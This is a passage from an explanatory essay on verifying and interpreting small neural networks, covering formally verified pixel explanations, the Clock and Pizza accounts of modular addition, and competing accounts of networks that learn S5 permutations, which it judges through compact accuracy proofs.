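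The digit explanations included many dark background pixels. Wu and colleagues suggest that, to tell a 2 from a 0 or a 3, a network has to detect that certain places are not white. This is plausible, but the proofs in their main experiments do not test it, because a change of 5 per cent is far too small to turn a dark pixel white.

They also tested 100 explanations from Anchors on each dataset by keeping the chosen pixels and replacing the rest with parts of other images. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic-sign explanations held through all 1,000 replacements. They list VeriX at 100 per cent in the same table, but its proofs cover only changes within ε. Nobody replaced the whole background around a VeriX explanation, so the comparison does not show that VeriX would have done better on this test.

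### Separating the needed pixels from the undecided ones

VeriX puts a pixel in the explanation whether the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. On large networks, the verifier usually runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore sorts the features into three groups: invariants, which the verifier has proved irrelevant; counterfactuals, for which it has found a counterexample; and unknowns. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, listed separately.

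They also let a pixel vary in all later checks once it is unknown, whereas VeriX would hold it fixed, so the search for counterexamples can cover more inputs. The table compares the two procedures on networks trained with earlier researchers' methods to resist small changes, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. The results are averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

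| Network and images | Procedure | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 units, digits | Usual | 248 | 0 | 248 (100%) | 45 min |
| | Three groups | 255 | 160 | 94 (37%) | 10 min |
| 24,600 units, photographs | Usual | 461 | 0 | 461 (100%) | 150 min |
| | Three groups | 462 | 210 | 252 (54%) | 19 min |
| 230,000 units, digits | Usual | 452 | 0 | 452 (100%) | 239 min |
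| | Three groups | 457 | 207 | 249 (55%) | 74 min |
| 230,000 units, photographs | Usual | 731 | 0 | 731 (100%) | 425 min |
| | Three groups | 733 | 467 | 266 (36%) | 109 min |

With the usual procedure, the verifier did not show that any pixel in these explanations was needed. The three groups make that visible, and the new procedure also finds hundreds of counterexamples much faster. Both procedures in the table use the same improved search, which starts from the closest miss in the previous check and varies only the new pixel, so the search does not explain the difference between them. But it affects how many pixels stay undecided. With three groups on the smaller digit network, the improved program found 160 counterexamples, while checking one pixel at a time with the older search found 129. A pixel can therefore be left "unknown" because the search is weak or because the problem is hard.

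A counterexample found while unknown features also vary does not prove that the explanation needs the feature under test. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their method on a classifier with nine medical measurements. With the seventh measurement fixed, the verifier proved that the eighth could vary without changing the prediction. When both could vary, it found a counterexample, so the eighth went into the explanation as a counterfactual. But the explanation also fixes the seventh, which makes the eighth provably irrelevant. The result therefore does not meet their definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any further feature irrelevant. We can accept these explanations as sufficient, but we should be careful about calling every counterfactual feature necessary.

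### FAME

Checking pixels one at a time is slow, but pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. On the input (1, 1, 1), for example, f stays at 1 if only a or only c changes, but falls to 0 if both do. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) compute a cautious limit on how much each pixel could help each rival class. The program can free a group of pixels together if, for every rival class, the group's limits add up to no more than the predicted class's guaranteed lead.

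In one of their examples, the predicted class leads one class by 10 points and another by 20. Pixel 1 could reduce the first lead by up to 2 points and the second by up to 8, pixel 2 could reduce them by 7 and 4, and pixel 3 by 3 and 3. The program starts with pixel 3, which could remove at most 30% of either lead, compared with 40% for pixel 1 and 70% for pixel 2. It then adds pixel 1. Together the two pixels could reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11 points, so the program frees both. Adding pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12, which is more than the 10-point lead, so pixel 2 stays fixed. After each round the program recomputes the limits for smaller sets of changes, which usually makes them less conservative and lets it free more pixels.

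Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, on four networks with 20 hidden ReLU units. FAME's optional last stage passes the result to an exact verifier.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, fast stage | FAME with exact stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
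| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was always faster in its first stage, and its explanations were smaller on three of the four networks. A cautious method can find a smaller explanation than an exact one because VeriX+ guarantees only that no single pixel can be dropped, and a different search path can lead to a smaller set, as with {c} and {a, b}.

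Before the exact stage, 44 of the 225 pixels were still candidates for removal on the fully connected digit network, compared with 104 of 122 on the convolutional one. The exact stage removed on average fewer than one of these pixels for the first network and about nine for the second, so most of them stayed in the explanation.

They also tried a deeper network for small photographs, with connections that skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. With ε at 2/255, a single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes. The full method's reported average is 241, which is puzzling because its last step can only free more pixels. The two averages probably cover different sets of images. By these averages, the explanation keeps between about half and three quarters of the picture. The pixels it keeps are provably sufficient,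 but nobody knows how many of them are needed.

### What the permitted changes leave out

A proof settles the claim only for the inputs that ε permits. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a network recognised a handwritten 0. With ε at 1 per cent, the verifier proved that every pixel was irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. As ε grew, more pixels became necessary. All of these explanations are correct, but each covers a different set of inputs, and nothing about the network makes one value of ε preferable. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the results for several values together and letting the user choose.

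Even a well-chosen ε permits changes that users may not care about. Each free pixel can become slightly lighter or darker independently of the others, which produces faint static that a camera would rarely record. But ε excludes moving a digit one pixel to the left, because this turns some black pixels white. An explanation can therefore hold under every permitted change and still fail on the next photograph of the same object.

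Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a model that diagnoses skin disease. An explanation of its diagnosis might be that only the lesion matters, when in fact patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. A prover could expose this, but only if the permitted changes include a change of skin tone, which alters thousands of pixels together by far more than a few per cent. Someone would first have to specify exactly which images show the same lesion on different skin. De Palma and colleagues expect that the methods may need substantial adaptation for text, because words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can.

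## Arithmetic networks, where every input can be checked

A prover is useful when a network has too many possible inputs to test them all, but some networks have so few that a computer can try every one. In addition modulo 113, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, so "this network adds every pair correctly" is a numerically universal claim.

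As with XOR, checking the output for every input does not show how the network adds, and an account of how one network adds may be false of another. Researchers have made all three kinds of claim about arithmetic networks: claims about the outputs, about the mechanism in one network, and about every network trained on the task.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 rounds into training, when it learned to add them too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

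By the end of training, the average loss on the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough to rule out even one mistake. When the network gets a sum wrong, it assigns the right answer a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. The total over all the unseen pairs was about 0.002. The network had learned the training pairs perfectly long before, so we can permanently accept the claim about its outputs.

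To explain how the network does this, Nanda and colleagues proposed that it turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

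Adding hours on a clock face works the same way, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1. To add 10 and 5, we convert them to the angles 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so its angle is 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the opposite hour, 9, scores −1.

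With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so one frequency hardly separates them. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). On frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands next to the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. But if all five frequencies count equally, that answer scores only 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

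### How well the account held up

Several measurements could have contradicted this account. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, over all pairs and all 113 possible answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, a simple formula in a single frequency explained at least 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and changed no answers.

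The account also implies that the scores depend on ten directions in the MLP activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get from giving every answer the same probability.

They also used the account to explain grokking. If the network replaces memorised answers with the circular method, the five frequencies should become useful before accuracy on unseen pairs improves. The measurements supported this. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the network increasingly depended on these frequencies for the training pairs, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

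The account is not exact. Seventy-nine neurons fitted less well, and deleting the unexplained parts lowers the loss, so those parts must affect the network's output, even if they only make it worse. We should reject the claim that the network computes only these formulas. The weaker claim, that it stores numbers as angles at five frequencies and scores answers by the cosines of their distance from the sum, has survived severe tests, so we can accept it for now. Later work showed that how the network gets from the two separate angles to their sum is less certain.

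### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and looked for it in other networks, which added modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with constant attention, which always weights the two inputs equally. This network learned to add perfectly, but apparently by another method, which they called the Pizza.

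The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies inside the circle at an angle of 225°, the average of 300° and 150°. Doubling this gives 450°, which is 90° after a full turn, or 3 o'clock again. A network can double an angle t approximately without multiplying anything, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and two ordinary units can compute an absolute value.

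The methods predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5, so a Pizza network's confidence should be much lower for the second sum, while a Clock network's should be the same for both. For 10 + 4 the midpoint is the centre, and the Pizza method fails. A real network can get around this by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

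When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. The network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and its errors occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza method predicts. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91 per cent. An ordinary transformer reduced in the same way showed no dependence on the difference and got every sum right with three circles.

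This is a counterexample to the claim that every network trained to add in this way uses the Clock. It meets Popper's requirement of a reproducible effect, because Zhong and colleagues could produce it at will. They trained many networks with attention set between constant and normal. Networks with attention closer to constant tended towards the Pizza, and those with attention closer to normal tended towards the Clock. The result does not count against Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network, which had normal attention.

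The two methods did not cover all the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, and some of the other networks had Lissajous curves, the looping patterns that appear when waves of different frequencies are plotted against each other. Those networks may also work with frequencies. Others put the numbers roughly along a line, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of them for later.

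### One description for both

Two studies from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

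A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a frequency can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle. For example, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 37 from 45, but the other frequencies do. McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks find the answer by combining such groups, whatever the details of the calculation.

This description is vaguer than the Clock or the Pizza, since it allows both, but it still has consequences that can fail. One is that networks should need few frequencies even for a large modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove that m frequencies chosen at random put every wrong answer at least a fraction δ below the right one, with probability at least ρ, if

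m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10 per cent gap, four frequencies are enough when n is 113, and eight when n is 12,769. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no learned table of inputs, which used about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

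They also found that the input to nearly every first-layer neuron, before negative sums become zero, is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants. This is a sum of waves, whereas the Clock requires products. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, drew the stronger conclusion that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as typical and plotted the first-layer inputs for every pair of numbers. A Clock should put the points on the edge of a circle. In both networks, they filled a disc, as the midpoints of the Pizza would. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the designs with constant and normal attention also gave nearly the same distribution of neurons, though the small difference was statistically significant.

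Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock cannot arise under their assumptions, but the proof adds little because they assume that each neuron receives a sum of waves. Their argument rests mainly on their measurements, which compare networks at a different point from the earlier studies. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to activations after negative values had been set to zero. That step can itself turn a sum of waves into something containing products, so both fits can be right.

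Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that attention does the multiplying. They worked modulo 59 and did not examine Nanda and colleagues' network, so we should suspend judgement on that part of the original account. The stored angles and the final scores are not in dispute. The claim that all networks use the Clock is false on either view, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find it in none and Zhong and colleagues find it only in some. The claim that ordinary and constant-attention transformers add in different ways seemed well supported in 2023 but is now undecided.

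Work in 2026 extended the circular account to other tasks. One can multiply modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that when the numbers are relabelled by their exponents, a network trained to multiply uses only a few frequencies, as in addition. In the original coordinates its weights seemed to use every frequency at once, so researchers had thought that networks multiply by some quite different method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model that adds numbers given as images combines periodic features by the same trigonometric identities. An apparent difference between two networks can therefore come from the researcher's choice of coordinates,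 which makes it harder to establish that the networks work differently.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system the group S₅. Each network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the result of doing b and then a. There are 14,400 pairs, so a computer can again check every one.

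Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the circular method. Rotations can be written as small tables of numbers, or matrices, and multiplying the matrices adds the angles. Every finite group has matrices that behave like this. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix ρ(a) for each shuffle, multiplies the two to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

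tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c equals ab. Two such patterns of scores explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in one network's 120 outputs.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into classes, called cosets, by where a particular card goes. Take a neuron that tests whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. One part of its input depends on which place shuffle b sends that card to, and the other on which place shuffle a brings to place 1:

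| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b sends card 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a brings the card here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If b sends the card to place 2 and a brings the card in place 2 to the front, the parts are −2 and 2, which cancel out. They cancel only when the places match, so a nonzero sum means the card ends up somewhere other than the front. The neuron cannot output negative numbers, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative sums. With enough of these neurons, for different cards and places, the network can identify the shuffle.

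Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions, but said it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions even in such a simple setting. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results still favored the account. The interventions could have counted against the account, but the results supported it only weakly, because they can also favor it when it is false.

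### Proofs shorter than a full check

Wu and colleagues also compared the explanations using a different kind of test, introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a network on every input proves its accuracy without any explanation. But someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less computation, just as someone who knows that addition doesn't depend on order can skip half of the addition table. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees measure how good the explanation is.

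Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. Their explanation is that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates. The hard cases are inputs such as 30, 29, 29, 29, where the 30 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

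Their first shortcut uses a mathematical property of attention. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. Further shortcuts use more of the explanation, such as by treating attention as if it depended only on a number's size.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
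| Check only the simple inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes sixteen times less again, but its bound is much lower. Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network that follows the explanation exactly scores the right answer 5 points above every other. If the real network's differences from the explanation can reduce this lead by at most 3 points, the real network must be right too. If they might reduce it by 6, the proof has to count the input as a possible error, even though the network may well get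 it right.

Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, which is some evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to. Its main weakness is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks, where errors pass through many layers.

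### What the bounds settled

Wu and colleagues first proposed a third account of the shuffling networks, in which the matrices from Chughtai and colleagues' account rearrange a small set of points, much as the shuffles rearrange the cards. For the matrices that matter most in S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles a pair of these points, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons.

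This explains, as the earlier accounts did not, why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The type learned less often needs a set of at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on S₅ and turned the explanations into proofs of lower bounds on accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that accuracy was 100 per cent. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4 per cent. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network. They could not get a useful bound from Chughtai and colleagues' account either, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

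The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the others. Wu and colleagues looked at the weights of the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not have the structure that the account describes. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The average over the other 55 was 91.7 per cent, which accounts for all of the overall average.

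The program that computes the bound checks the real weights, so a false explanation can make the guarantee useless but not false. A bound near 100 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the network closely resembles the idealised one, though a rival explanation might yield an equally good proof. A bound of 0 is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may only have written a poor proof. Wu and colleagues concede that their assumptions for the coset proof may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

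So we can accept the new account for now in the 45 networks where it guaranteed at least 95 per cent, and reject it in the 45 whose weights contradict it. In the remaining ten or so, the weights fit but the guarantee is weaker, so we should wait for a better proof before judging. We should regard the coset account as incomplete because it allows many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers, and does not explain why the network learned weights that work. Its zeros alone are not enough reason to reject it.

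Much of what both earlier teams observed was correct. In all 100 networks, the neurons had the matrix patterns that Chughtai and colleagues described and also sorted shuffles into cosets, as Stander and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to a shuffle has both properties exactly when it fits the new account. The earlier teams had reached conflicting conclusions even though their observations of single neurons were consistent, and neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

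Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for judging mechanistic explanations in general, because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Proof length gives a definite measure of simplicity, but comparisons between explanations still depend on how skilfully someone turns each one into a proof. In the S₅ study, Jaburi and colleagues found no mechanical way to do this conversion.

### Claims about every network

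The claim that "all networks trained on this task work like this" is strictly universal, because anyone can train another network from new random weights or with more layers. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of this claim. Strong universality means that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they follow common principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways.

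The paper's own experiments refuted the strong version. Networks trained on the same group from different random weights learned different sets of matrices, in different numbers and in a different order. The experiments did not refute the weak version, but it rules out very little until someone specifies the principles.

For the S₅ networks, the verdict on a claim depends heavily on its wording. "Every network trained this way has the structure that Wu and colleagues describe" has 45 counterexamples. "At least half of them do" is undecided, because finding the structure in 55 of 100 networks is compatible with a true share of about 46 to 63 per cent, using the same kind of bounds as in the neuron example. "Every network has both the matrix patterns and the cosets" had no exceptions in 100 networks. That corroborates the claim for this design and this group, but the true rate of exceptions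 could still be as high as 2.95 per cent.

McCracken and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or the looser groupings found in modular addition. They tested only the two extremes, addition, which has very little structure, and shuffles, which contain every other finite group. A single group on which networks reliably use neither kind of grouping would refute the conjecture, as long as the definition of a grouping doesn't change during the search.
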